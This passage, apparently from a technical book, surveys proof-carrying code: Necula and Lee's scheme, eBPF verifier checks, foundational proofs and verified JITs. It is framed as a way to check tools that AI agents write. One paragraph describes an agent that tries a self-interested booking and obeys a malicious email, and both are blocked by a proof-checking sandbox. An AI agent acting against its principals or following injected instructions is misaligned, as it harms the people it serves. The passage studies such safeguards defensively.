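The arithmetic rule needs its proviso because the processor's arithmetic wraps round. If e were 2⁶⁴ + 5, adding and subtracting 8 would give 5. Necula and Lee build the wrap-round into the logic, so their proof is about the numbers the processor computes, unlike the proof about `spent` on Hoare's toy computer. Their theorem prover produced the proof automatically, and the host's checker confirmed it in 1.4 milliseconds.

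Now change line 5 to `if r1 = 0 go to 7`. Since r1 holds an address, the jump practically never happens, and the program overwrites the data word whatever the tag is. The last part of the condition for line 1 becomes:

r0 ⊕ 8 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)

If the producer sends the old proof with this code, the check fails at the implication. The proof derives wr(r0 ⊕ 8) from the assumption that the tag is not zero, but the assumption in the host's formula is only that the address is not zero. The producer cannot find a new proof either. If an entry at address 1000 has tag 0 and its data word, at 1008, is not writable, then the precondition is true and the new condition is false, so no sound set of rules can derive the condition from the precondition.

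The date converter that contains `spent := 0` would fail in the same way. In machine code, that line writes to the counter's address, so the verification condition includes `wr` for that address. If the policy makes only the tool's own memory writable, the producer cannot prove the condition.

### Altered code and altered proofs

The check does not depend on who wrote or delivered the code. If someone changes the code, the verification condition usually changes too, and the old proof no longer matches it. If someone changes the proof, it either breaks a rule or proves a different formula. If an attacker changes both so that they match again, the new proof is valid for the altered code, so that code is safe to run.

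Some changes to the code do not change the verification condition. If line 4 adds 2 instead of 1, every entry in the table above stays the same, because none of the conditions depends on the value that the program stores. The old proof still passes, and the program now computes the wrong number without touching any forbidden memory. Necula and Lee call their packages tamper-proof, but the check guarantees only that a modified program that passes still follows the policy. A digital signature would reveal even this change, but it establishes only where the code came from, and unsafe programs can be signed too. When an agent writes its own tools, the origin is already known, so a signature adds little.

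The code consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's loop invariants either. Each one must meet the same three conditions as the purchasing loop's invariant, so a false invariant makes the verification condition impossible to prove.

Invariants also keep proofs small. In the backward computation, a branch copies the condition for the code after it into both cases. Twenty simple if-statements in a row can therefore produce about a million copies of the final condition. An invariant placed between two of them splits the program into pieces with separate, much shorter proofs. Necula and Lee suggest adding invariants for this purpose even where there is no loop.

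### Proofs as typed expressions

The checker has to be small enough for people to inspect, or the host has little reason to trust its result. Necula and Lee kept it small by turning proof checking into type checking. Many programming languages give each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and a type checker rejects a program that uses text where a number belongs. The Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, is a small typed language that Harper, Honsell and Plotkin designed for describing logics. It has a type pf F for every formula F, and the expressions of this type are the proofs of F.

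Each rule of the logic becomes a constant that works like a function. The rule for "and", called andi, takes two formulas p and r, a proof of p and a proof of r, and returns an expression of type pf (p ∧ r). The rule for "implies", impi, takes p, r and a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of r. It returns an expression of type pf (p ⇒ r). In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula gives this proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F) as an example:

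```
impi F (F ∧ F) (λu : pf F. andi F F u u)
```

The part beginning with λ is a function whose argument u is a proof of F. Inside it, andi uses u twice to build a proof of F ∧ F, so the function turns a proof of F into a proof of F ∧ F, as impi requires. If the producer had written `andi F G u u`, the checker would have rejected the whole expression because the second u is a proof of F where a proof of G belongs. In logic, an assumption may be used only within the argument that makes it. LF enforces this automatically because u is a local variable that nothing outside the function can refer to.

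A new safety policy needs only a new list of constants, and the type checker stays the same. Necula and Lee's type checker took about five pages of C, short enough that a programmer who distrusted it could write their own. Lean and Rocq check proofs on the same principle, with richer type systems.

LF proofs are bulky, however. The formula F ⇒ (F ∧ F) contains F three times and its proof contains it six times. For a conjunction of n copies of F, the proof can contain F about n²/2 times. Necula's remedy is to leave blanks:

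```
impi _ _ (λu : _. andi _ _ u u)
```

The checker fills in the proof's blanks as it goes. The host's formula is F ⇒ (F ∧ F), so the blanks after impi must be F and F ∧ F. andi must then produce a proof of F ∧ F, which determines the remaining blanks. The filled-in parts come from the host's own formula, so the checker doesn't have to check their types.

*Oracle-based checking of untrusted software* (Necula and Rahul, 2001) replaces the written proof with a string of bits supplied by the producer. The checker works backwards from the formula, looking for rules that could produce it, and uses the bits to choose when several rules fit. It needs no bits when only one rule fits, and two bits to choose among four. Wrong bits can lead the search to a dead end but can't make it accept a false formula. For the type safety of machine code compiled from Java, the strings averaged 12% of the size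 of the code, a thirtieth of the size of earlier written proofs. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* reports proofs that are 10–40% of the size of the code, so the factor of thirty must refer to a more verbose format. The method works best for simple properties, where few rules fit at each step.

### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that the kernel runs on every packet arriving from the network to decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but write only to the scratch memory. It also required every branch to go forward. Each instruction can then run at most once, so the filter must finish, and termination is easy to check by inspecting the code.

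They wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are standard formats for network traffic.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
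| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they call a toy. When it could not finish a proof, the programmer gave it another fact of arithmetic to use, such as that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0.

They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, and compared them with three alternatives. The BSD Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interprets filters written in a small language and checks each memory access as it happens. It was about ten times slower than the filters with proofs. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code, and the filters with proofs ran about 25% faster than filters with those checks. The third alternative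 was to write filters in the safe part of the language Modula-3 and trust the compiler. Necula's 1997 paper reports that the filters with proofs ran about twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters.

The 25% difference is the best measure of how much run-time checks slow a filter, because Necula and Lee made the fault-isolated filters by adding checks to the same hand-written code. They also gave those filters an easier policy, which let them read a whole 2,048-byte block around the packet. The larger differences have other causes as well. Interpretation is slow with or without safety checks, and a person who tunes 28 instructions by hand will often produce faster code than a compiler. Part of the Modula-3 result does come from the proofs, though. Every packet is at least 64 bytes long, which makes many bounds checks unnecessary. The policy's precondition states this minimum length, but Modula-3's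 types had no way to express it.

Checking the proof takes time before the first packet arrives. The TCP filter made up for that time by running faster, after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the 1,000 packets per second that Necula and Lee observed, 28,000 packets arrive in 28 seconds. A filter runs far longer than that, but a tool that an agent writes, uses once and throws away may never save as much time as the check takes, so speed is not the best reason for it to carry a proof.

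The four filters have no loops, but a fifth routine, which computes a checksum in 39 instructions, has one that needed a handwritten invariant. The routine's proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

### Where the proofs come from

A producer can make a proof easier by changing the code. If it's hard to show that an array index stays in range, the producer can insert a test before the access. In the branch where the test succeeds, the verification condition includes the fact that the index is in range, and the proof becomes trivial. This brings back one run-time check, but only where the producer needs it.

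For larger programs, a compiler can generate the material for the proof. Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, describe Touchstone, which translates a type-safe subset of C into optimised Alpha machine code. Consider a loop that adds up an array:

```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < length(a) do
    s := s + a[i];  i := i + 1
```

A safe language normally tests 0 ≤ i < length(a) before each use of a[i]. Touchstone removes the test because the loop condition guarantees the upper bound, and i starts at 0 and only grows. Touchstone also records i ≥ 0 as part of the loop invariant. The verification condition then requires a[i] to be readable, which follows from 0 ≤ i < length(a) by a rule in the policy. The theorem prover only has to repeat reasoning that the compiler has already done.

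On eight test programs, including a sorting routine and several image filters, Touchstone's compiled code ran on average about 10% faster than the GNU compiler's output and 12% slower than the output of the manufacturer's compiler. The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code. In two of the programs, Touchstone had to leave run-time checks in place because the array indices came from other data structures and their safety depended on the program as a whole.

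Touchstone is a certifying compiler, which emits a proof with each program it translates. A certified compiler instead comes with a proof about the compiler itself. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof that it translates correctly. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* compares a certified compiler to a builder who has passed a thorough examination, and a certifying compiler to a builder who hands over each house with a document showing that it is sound.

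CompCert's proof covers what the translated program does, while Touchstone's proofs cover only type and memory safety, so they would not catch a bug that turned every addition into a subtraction. But a certifying compiler like Touchstone is easier to change, because its users rely on the procedure that computes the verification condition and on the proof checker, and most revisions of the compiler affect neither. After even a small change to a certified compiler like CompCert, someone has to repair its proof. For an agent that keeps improving its own code generator, certifying each output is therefore easier than maintaining a proof of the generator, as long as the proofs cover the property that matters.

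### Types in place of proofs

Typed assembly language is a more restricted form of proof-carrying code. The compiler preserves type information in the machine code. For example, a label might carry the annotation that register r1 holds a pointer to a pair of integers whenever execution reaches it. The host checks that each instruction respects these types. The code needs no separate proof, because a fairly simple algorithm can reconstruct the proof from the annotations.

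The host can then enforce only what its types can express. Java's low-level code, which also relies on type checking, has no type for "writable if the word before it is not zero", so it could not express the policy for the kernel table. It also leaves array bounds to run-time checks. Foundational proof-carrying code instead uses a minimal checker and very detailed proofs.

A policy written in a full logic can also restrict the order of events. Necula's textbook chapter uses proofs to enforce Schneider's rule against sending after reading, without a monitor. The procedure that computes the verification condition keeps a history of the calls made so far, and before each send it requires a proof that the history is still "public". Under the policy's rules, an empty history is public and a public history stays public after a send, but no rule makes a history public once it contains a read. A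 program may contain both calls, provided its proof shows that no run makes them in the forbidden order. The host rejects an offending program before it starts, whereas a monitor would stop it partway through.

Necula argues that proofs could in principle enforce any policy that an interpreter can enforce with run-time checks, because the producer can always put the checks into the program and prove that they are there. Proofs can also cover requirements that are awkward to monitor, such as a limit on how many instructions a routine executes before it finishes.

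### Language models as producers

The producer can also be a language model. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024), an early attempt, proposed code completions that carry proofs. The user chooses a safety property from a list, such as "no path contains `..`". The system turns it into preconditions on the functions that touch the file system, and a language model then has to write code in which every call to these functions provably meets those preconditions. The prototype used GPT-4 and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to a total of five attempts.

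The single case study asked for a function that appends a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. GPT-4's ordinary Python version accepted `../../etc/passwd`, which leads outside the folder. The Dafny version passed verification on the first attempt, for about 11 cents. The proof was conditional, though, because GPT-4 met the requirement by adding preconditions that exclude dangerous names. Any code that calls the function must therefore prove that the name is harmless, and in a complete program, some other code would have to test the user's input. Kamran and colleagues also had to make sure that the preconditions did not contradict each other, because a function with contradictory preconditions can never be called and so satisfies any specification.

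*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each action instead of each program. Two parties, such as a family and a travel agency, agree on a formal contract, and the agency's agent does the work inside a sandbox called the Airlock. In the paper's example, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros in total, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each tool call needs a proof in Lean that these clauses hold throughout the call, for every response the tool's formal description allows. The Airlock works out the statement to prove, just as the kernel recomputes the verification condition, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

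In the example session, the agent books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros, with a proof that the clauses hold whatever the booking service replies. It also tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. Both calls fail because the statements to prove are false, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the agency's self-interest or the attack. The ratings come from another language model, and the parties have agreed to accept them. The proof therefore guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7, not that the hotel is pleasant.

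With proof-carrying code, the host checks a proof once, when it loads a program, while a contract of this kind needs a new proof for every action. The contract's advantage is that the theorems about the Airlock don't depend on any assumptions about the agent's code, so they would still hold if the agent rewrote itself between two calls, as long as it could not alter the Airlock or reach the protected services in some other way.

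A third variant attaches the proof to an answer. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ, and an AI system returns an output y for an input x with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1. In the paper's tax example, the proof would show that the amount follows from the signed documents under the published rules. It would not show that the documents are genuine or the rules correct, and it would not cover any free-form explanation that comes with the answer. Avni and colleagues require φ to be decidable, so a recipient who has the input could in principle evaluate the rule directly. Their main addition is a ledger that nobody can later alter. Before acting on an answer, its user commits the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time to this ledger, and reveals the proof only if an auditor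 asks for it.

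## What the host must trust, and which safe programs it rejects

A host that checks a proof before running a program still relies on several things that the proof doesn't establish. They make up its trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold in practice. In Necula and Lee's scheme the trusted base has five parts. Their program for the kernel table, which may write a data word only if the tag in front of it is not zero, shows how an error in each part could let harmful code through:

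- The safety policy lists what code may do. If its precondition made the data word writable without mentioning the tag, a program that ignores the tag would have a valid proof.
- The condition generator computes the formula to prove. If it left out wr(a) for one kind of write instruction, a program could use that instruction to write anywhere. Its proof would be valid, but the formula would be too weak.
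- The logic supplies the axioms and rules. Without its proviso, the rule e ⊕ d ⊖ d = e would give 5 = 2⁶⁴ + 5, and a producer can derive any formula at all from one false equation.
- The proof checker confirms each step. If it failed to compare types, it would accept `andi F G u u`, which turns a proof of a harmless F into a proof of F ∧ G for any G.
- The machine model describes what each instruction does. If a write covered 8 bytes in the model but 16 on the real processor, the program could overwrite the next entry's tag.

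The host must trust the condition generator as well as the proof checker, and the generator can be larger. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C, but Appel (2001) reports in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the condition generator of SpecialJ, a later system for compiled Java, had 23,000 lines. Appel thought that a machine-checked proof of such a generator would be daunting.

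### Proofs that start from the processor

Appel's solution was to remove the condition generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. In foundational proof-carrying code, the host describes the processor directly in mathematical logic. A machine state consists of registers r and a memory m, and the description of an instruction relates the state before it to the state (r′, m′) after it. For an instruction that adds registers j and k and puts the result in register i, the description is:

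r′(i) = r(j) + r(k) ∧ (∀x ≠ i. r′(x) = r(x)) ∧ m′ = m

The description of a load has the extra condition that the address is readable. A load that breaks the policy therefore has no next state, and the program gets stuck, as it would on Necula and Lee's imaginary processor. If s ↦ t means that one instruction leads from state s to state t, then:

s is safe if, for every state t reachable from s, there is a state u such that t ↦ u.

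A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever in memory the host loads it. The producer has to prove this statement, which represents the program as the list of numbers that make up its machine code. The host can write the statement without a condition generator.

Producers still use types to keep the proofs manageable. Under one typing rule, if x is the address of a pair with types τ₁ and τ₂, then the word at x has type τ₁ and the word at x + 1 has type τ₂. Earlier systems built such rules into the trusted logic. Appel instead defined a type as a set of values and proved each rule as a lemma from that definition. The producer sends the lemmas with the code and can introduce a new type system without changing the host.

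*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) counts the lines of code that the host must trust under each approach. The count was 50,000 to 200,000 for ordinary systems for running Java, 36,000 for SpecialJ, and 2,668 for the foundational system. Of these 2,668 lines, 803 are the proof checker and 1,465 describe the instructions of the Sparc processor. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Java figures include a runtime system and the foundational count doesn't. Early web browsers that ran Java had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about twelve such bugs, and 2,668 lines about one.

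The compiler that translates the checker could also be faulty, or an attacker could have tampered with it. Appel and colleagues point out that their checker compiles to only 3,900 instructions, so a determined person could compare them with the source code by hand.

Keeping the trusted base small required more proof effort. By 2001, the project had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, and its treatment of data that a program can change in place was still preliminary. The natural definition of types for such data required the set of all types to be bigger than itself, a problem that delayed the researchers for more than a year. A later collection of lemmas for Sparc programs was 287,285 lines long, and the checker processed it in about ten seconds. Producers can reuse such lemmas, so much of this work needs to be done only once.

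### How the Linux kernel checks programs

The Linux kernel checks other people's code on a much larger scale, and its standard check uses no proofs from the producer. The kernel can run small programs that, for example, filter network traffic or monitor the system. These are written in eBPF, an extended form of the BSD Packet Filter's language. Before the kernel runs a program, its verifier has to find an argument that the program is safe. This verification is partial because it aims to guarantee only that the program accesses memory safely and always finishes.

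The verifier goes through the program path by path. It records a lower and an upper bound for each register's value, and whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. If x lies between 0 and 10 and y between 0 and 5, then x + y lies between 0 and 15. After the test `if x < 4`, the range of x shrinks to 0–3 on one path and 4–10 on the other. The verifier treats a pointer as a known object plus a range of offsets, and allows an access only if the whole range fits inside the object. The method is sound if the computed ranges contain every value that can occur.

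Each branch can double the number of paths. The verifier skips a path if an earlier visit to the same point covered all its possible values. It rejects the program after processing a million instructions, counting an instruction again each time it reaches it. The verifier can therefore reject a safe program just because it has too many paths.

Programs that the verifier accepts can still do damage. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that it lets through. In one real case, a monitoring program filled only the first part of a buffer and then passed on the whole buffer. For short shell commands, the unfilled part contained what looked like kernel addresses, which are useful to an attacker. The verifier's policy lets monitoring programs with a certain permission use memory they have not filled, so this was a gap in the policy rather than a mistake in applying it.

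The verifier has also accepted programs that break its own rules. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) noted in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* that some of its bugs were already listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years proving parts of its range tracking correct. They found that some operations computed wrong ranges on their own, although a later step shared by all operations corrected them. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) report in *Keel* that the verifier's routine tests now include Agni, which translates the range-tracking code into logic and checks it with an SMT solver. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) proves the correctness of a multiplication routine that has been in the kernel since Linux 6.18. These proofs cover only the verifier's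 arithmetic.

Kernel developers disagree about how much such bugs matter. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, calls the verifier the security boundary for eBPF, because the kernel has to accept untrusted programs. A reader's comment on the news site LWN quotes Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code, as saying that the permission to load these programs "is effectively root". If so, anyone with that permission can already take over the machine, and a verifier bug gives them nothing new. This argument doesn't help the owner of an agent whose loader runs with high privileges and installs code that a model wrote, because the check on that code may be the only barrier.

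### A safe program that fails

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer:

```
n := get_stack(buf, 800)
if n < 0 then return
get_stack(buf + n, 800 - n)
```

`get_stack` writes a record of at most the given length and returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if it failed. If the first call writes n bytes, the second record starts at byte n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier correctly computes that n and 800 − n each lie between 0 and 800, but it cannot record that they are related. It therefore computes a range of 0 to 1,600 for their sum and rejects the program. The quick method for verifying neural networks loses information in the same way.

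More precise methods can track relations between registers, but they would slow the kernel's analysis and add a lot of code to it. In practice, programmers rearrange their code until the verifier accepts it. A harmless change by the compiler can then make it fail again.

### Proofs for the checks that fail

In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Sun and Su let the producer supply a proof when the verifier's own reasoning is too weak. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, submitted their system, BCF, to the kernel's developers. The verifier works as usual until a check fails, and then the following happens:

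1. The verifier traces back from the failed check to the instructions that influenced it.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records each value as an exact formula instead of a range.
3. It builds the formula P ∧ ¬C, where P is the condition for taking this path and C is the check that failed. If no values make the formula true, the check can't fail on this path.
4. It sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which uses the SMT solver cvc5 to find a proof that no such values exist.
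5. The kernel checks the proof, and the verifier carries on with the improved information.

In the buffer example, P is 0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and C is n + (800 − n) ≤ 800. The left side of C simplifies to 800, so ¬C becomes 800 > 800, which is false. The real proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

A proof can also show that a path is impossible. In Sun's example, a variable can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier's record of the variable's bits also allows −136. So the verifier examines a branch that runs only if the variable equals −136, finds a fault there and rejects the program. A 715-step proof shows that this branch can never run.

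The kernel computes the formula itself, as the host did in the 1996 scheme, so it doesn't have to trust a solver with more than 500,000 lines of code. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. Cai and colleagues later found that 98.6% of the proofs in their tests took 12 to 13 microseconds each to check. BCF also adds about 5,000 lines of proof checker to the kernel, plus the code that builds the formulas.

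Starovoitov (2025) replied on the developers' mailing list with questions that were "not a review yet". Many of the rejections looked alike to him, and he asked which gaps in the verifier caused them, beyond the paper's three examples. If a few patterns explain most of the failures, it might be simpler to improve the verifier. Sun answered with a rough list of error messages, but one message can have many causes, so the list doesn't settle the question. In October 2026, Fink still described the standard verifier as both finding and checking its own safety arguments inside the kernel.

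### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

A single unsound rule makes BCF's whole proof checker unsound. Sun argued that the checker is easy to maintain because its 50 rules are independent, so adding one doesn't break the others. When Cai and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found 13 bugs. For some rules, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the producer had written. Those rules accounted for 7.2% of the steps in the proofs for BCF's own evaluation. Another of the 13 bugs lets the checker write past the end of an array, although Sun had reported that automatic tools found no memory errors in it.

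Another bug arises because machine arithmetic wraps round. One rule replaces y·a < x·a with a formula that contains no multiplication and is true only if y < x for positive a, or y > x for negative a. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but it can fail for signed 8-bit numbers. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64·2 wraps round to −128, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false, because a is positive and 64 is not less than 0. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one. Cai and colleagues used it to write a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepts for any formula, so an attacker could attach the proof to an unsafe program.

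Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness. Its invariant is that every conclusion so far follows from the formula P ∧ ¬C. Each rule preserves the invariant, so if the last conclusion is "false", no values can make the formula true. They proved this for a version of the checker written in Lean, then proved that about 6,600 lines of C accept a proof only if the Lean version does. The second proof has 52,398 lines, and AI tools helped to write it.

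Keel also limits its own running time and memory in proportion to the size of its input, since a short malicious proof could otherwise keep the kernel busy for a very long time. It ran 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall. The host must still trust the C compiler, the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic and of C, and the eBPF verifier, which decides which formula needs a proof. Keel doesn't eliminate false rejections. Of 1,588 program files, most of them variants of the same programs, a kernel with either checker rejected 362.

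### A small trusted base, automation and few false rejections

BCF reduces false rejections by adding a checker alongside the kernel's old verifier, which enlarges the trusted base. Fink and three colleagues want a checker to replace the verifier entirely. The producer would send an invariant for each loop, so the kernel would check it instead of searching for one. Their prototype handles only part of eBPF so far. The proof generator and the checker would also need a common safety policy covering every kernel function that eBPF programs may call, and someone would have to update it as the kernel changes.

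Other designs give up some automation. In VEP, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, the programmer annotates the code, and a small checker confirms the resulting proof. An earlier project, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs, and its developers abandoned it. *Rex* has no separate verifier. Programmers write in the safe part of Rust, and run-time checks enforce properties such as termination, but the host must trust Rust's compiler and runtime.

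For an agent that writes its own tools, a false rejection often does little harm because the model can rewrite the tool and try again. This works best if the error message shows what went wrong. The eBPF verifier's final message marks only where checking stopped. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) points out that this can be far from the code that caused the failure.

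Accepting one unsafe tool can do much more harm than rejecting a safe one, and an agent with unlimited attempts has more chances to hit on a flaw in the checker, whether or not it is looking for one. The agent's owner therefore has good reason to prefer a small trusted base, even if the loader then rejects more safe tools.

Rejecting too many safe programs can also undermine safety. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that kernel developers have added helper functions to get around the verifier's limits. An eBPF program can call these functions, but the verifier doesn't check the code inside them, so every new helper adds to the code the host must trust.

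### Wrong models and faulty hardware

Even a foundational proof depends on the description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved safety properties of xv6, a small operating system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they don't have to trust the compiler, but they do rely on the official formal model of the RISC-V processor design. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model.

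If nobody had noticed the error in the model, a proof could have relied on it and still passed every check. The theorem also assumes that one processor core's writes become visible to the others in a particular order, so it doesn't cover a chip with weaker ordering. No proof can show that a model matches a physical chip. Appel and colleagues suggest testing the model by turning it into a simulator and comparing its results with those of the real machine.

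A model can include hardware failures that its writer has thought of. The xv6 proof, for example, covers a loss of power at any moment. But most machine models assume that memory keeps its contents until an instruction changes them. In the kernel-table example, an electrical disturbance could change a tag from 0 to 1, and the proved program would then write a data word it should have left alone. On some memory chips, a program can flip bits in one row by reading neighbouring rows repeatedly and very rapidly. The policy may allow every one of those reads, and the proof that the program never writes outside its own memory would still be valid.

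## Proofs about code that changes while it runs

A host that checks a proof once and then runs the code many times relies on the code staying the same. But instructions are numbers in the same memory as data, and a program that may write to that part of memory can replace its own next instruction. Consider this loop, with the address of each instruction on the left:

```
100  spent := spent + price
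101  mem[100] := "spent := 0"
102  go to 100
```

Hoare's assignment rule gives a correct triple for line 100. If `spent` is 4 and `price` is 3 before the line first runs, `spent` is 7 afterwards. Line 101 then overwrites line 100, so the second time round the instruction at address 100 sets `spent` to 0. Every step of the proof followed the rules, but in Hoare's logic the program text is a fixed part of the triple and no assignment can alter it, so the proof applies only to the original instruction.

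The simplest remedy is to prove that the program does not change its own instructions. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes a logic in which each triple has a frame condition that limits which parts of the state may differ afterwards. If the frame condition excludes the code's addresses, the proof also shows that the code is unchanged at the end. This is enough for most programs, but not for those that change their code on purpose.

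### Code as part of the precondition

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) treats instructions as ordinary data in memory. The precondition of each block of code specifies which instructions are present. For line 100, the claim becomes that if address 100 contains `spent := spent + price`, and `spent` is 4 and `price` is 3, then `spent` will be 7. Overwriting the address makes the precondition false, so the claim remains true but no longer applies. A second claim, whose precondition is that address 100 contains `spent := 0`, covers the later rounds.

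Written out naively, every proof would also have to list everything that a block leaves unchanged, including all the other code. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic for programs that work directly with memory, avoids this. Its main addition is the sign ∗. The statement p ∗ q is true of a state if the state splits into two parts that do not overlap, with p true of one part and q true of the other. The frame rule then says:

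from {p} c {q}, conclude {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}, for every r.

Here r can describe any part of the state that p doesn't describe, such as another block of code at address 200. The rule is sound because a triple in this logic holds only if c also leaves unchanged everything that p doesn't mention. When something overwrites address 100, we have to reconsider only the proofs whose preconditions mention that address.

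Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), found a simpler way to set this up. Write "code c" for the statement that the instructions c are in memory and safe to execute. Then

{p} c {q} means the same as {p ∗ code c} ∅ {q ∗ code c},

where ∅ is the empty program text. An ordinary triple is the special case in which the same code is present before and after. A program that rewrites itself simply has different code in its postcondition.

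New code in memory may not yet be safe to execute, because a processor keeps copies of instructions in an instruction cache and may go on executing an old copy after the memory has changed. Myreen's model of the processor includes this cache. In the model, newly written bytes count only as data until the program performs a particular kind of jump, which Myreen assumes clears the cache. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg left the cache out, so their proofs don't rule out the processor executing an old instruction.

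Myreen reports that they verified many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors. Some of these programs generated code as they ran, though none was a full compiler. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) objects that their method requires someone to write the invariants by hand and is too abstract for practical use. The examples are still small. Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, extends a tool for proving properties of machine code in Rocq to handle programs that alter parts of their own instructions. Buzzetti verified a toy program and sketched a proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while it runs.

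### A call that turns into a jump

A just-in-time compiler, or JIT, translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Myreen verified two JITs for a language with eight instructions, and the second one rewrites its own output. One of Myreen's test programs computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its instruction 0 says "if the two numbers are equal, go to instruction 6", and instruction 6 stops the program. The JIT first translates instruction 0 into something like this:

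```
    compare the two numbers
    if they are equal, go to L
    ecx := 1
    call generator
L:  ecx := 6
    call generator
```

The register `ecx` tells the code generator which instruction the program needs next. If the numbers differ, the first call runs. The generator translates instruction 1, puts the result at some free address G, and overwrites the two lines that called it:

```
    compare the two numbers
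    if they are equal, go to L
    go to G
L:  ecx := 6
    call generator
```

The next time the program reaches this point, it jumps straight to the translated code. The new jump occupies five bytes, the same as the pair of instructions it replaces, so nothing else has to move.

The generator keeps a table j, in which j(n) is the address of the translation of instruction n, if there is one yet. The proof uses an invariant about every place in the generated code that leads to an instruction n. Such a place contains either `ecx := n` and a call to the generator, or a direct jump to j(n). We can follow the rewrite through this invariant:

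1. The generator writes the translation of instruction 1 at G and records that j(1) = G. The existing jumps still have the right targets, so the invariant holds.
2. It replaces the call with `go to G`. The place now satisfies the second alternative instead of the first, so the invariant still holds.
3. The frame rule takes care of the memory that the generator didn't touch.

Both alternatives lead to the translation of instruction 1, so the rewrite doesn't change what the program computes.

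Nobody could have verified the generated code in advance, because it depends on the input. For example, if the two numbers are equal from the start, the generator never translates instruction 1. Myreen's proof is about the generator, and it covers every program in the small language and every order in which the pieces might be translated. The JIT-specific part took 2,550 lines, compared with 1,231 for Myreen's other JIT, which translates the whole program before running any of it. Both JITs accept the same language, so the difference roughly measures how much harder the proof becomes when code is generated on demand and changed in place.

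### One proof for everything a generator can write

Later projects have moved towards realistic compilers. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) presents a model JIT that reuses the correctness proofs of the C compiler CompCert for code generated at run time. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, goes further with a small JavaScript engine whose JIT speculates. For example, if a function has only added whole numbers so far, the JIT produces code that checks that the inputs are whole numbers and then does a fast whole-number addition. If the check fails, the engine returns to its slower interpreter. A missing check can make the engine treat a number as a memory address, and attackers exploit this kind of mistake in web browsers.

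Ebner's theorem covers the executable file, including all the machine code that its JIT can generate for any JavaScript program. The engine never executes an illegal instruction, accesses memory without permission, or runs an instruction that might be out of date in the cache. The proof first shows that everything a Lean model of the JIT can output is safe, then that the real JIT writes exactly what the model outputs. AI agents guided by Ebner wrote the engine and its 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks.

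Some of the JIT needed no proof. On one of the two kinds of processor it supports, the JIT first scans the code to guess the types of the variables in a loop. The generated code checks these guesses on entering the loop, so a wrong guess makes the program slower but not unsafe.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the engine computes the right answers. On its own, it doesn't even rule out a write to the wrong object within memory the engine is allowed to change, although the invariants used in the proof are much stronger.

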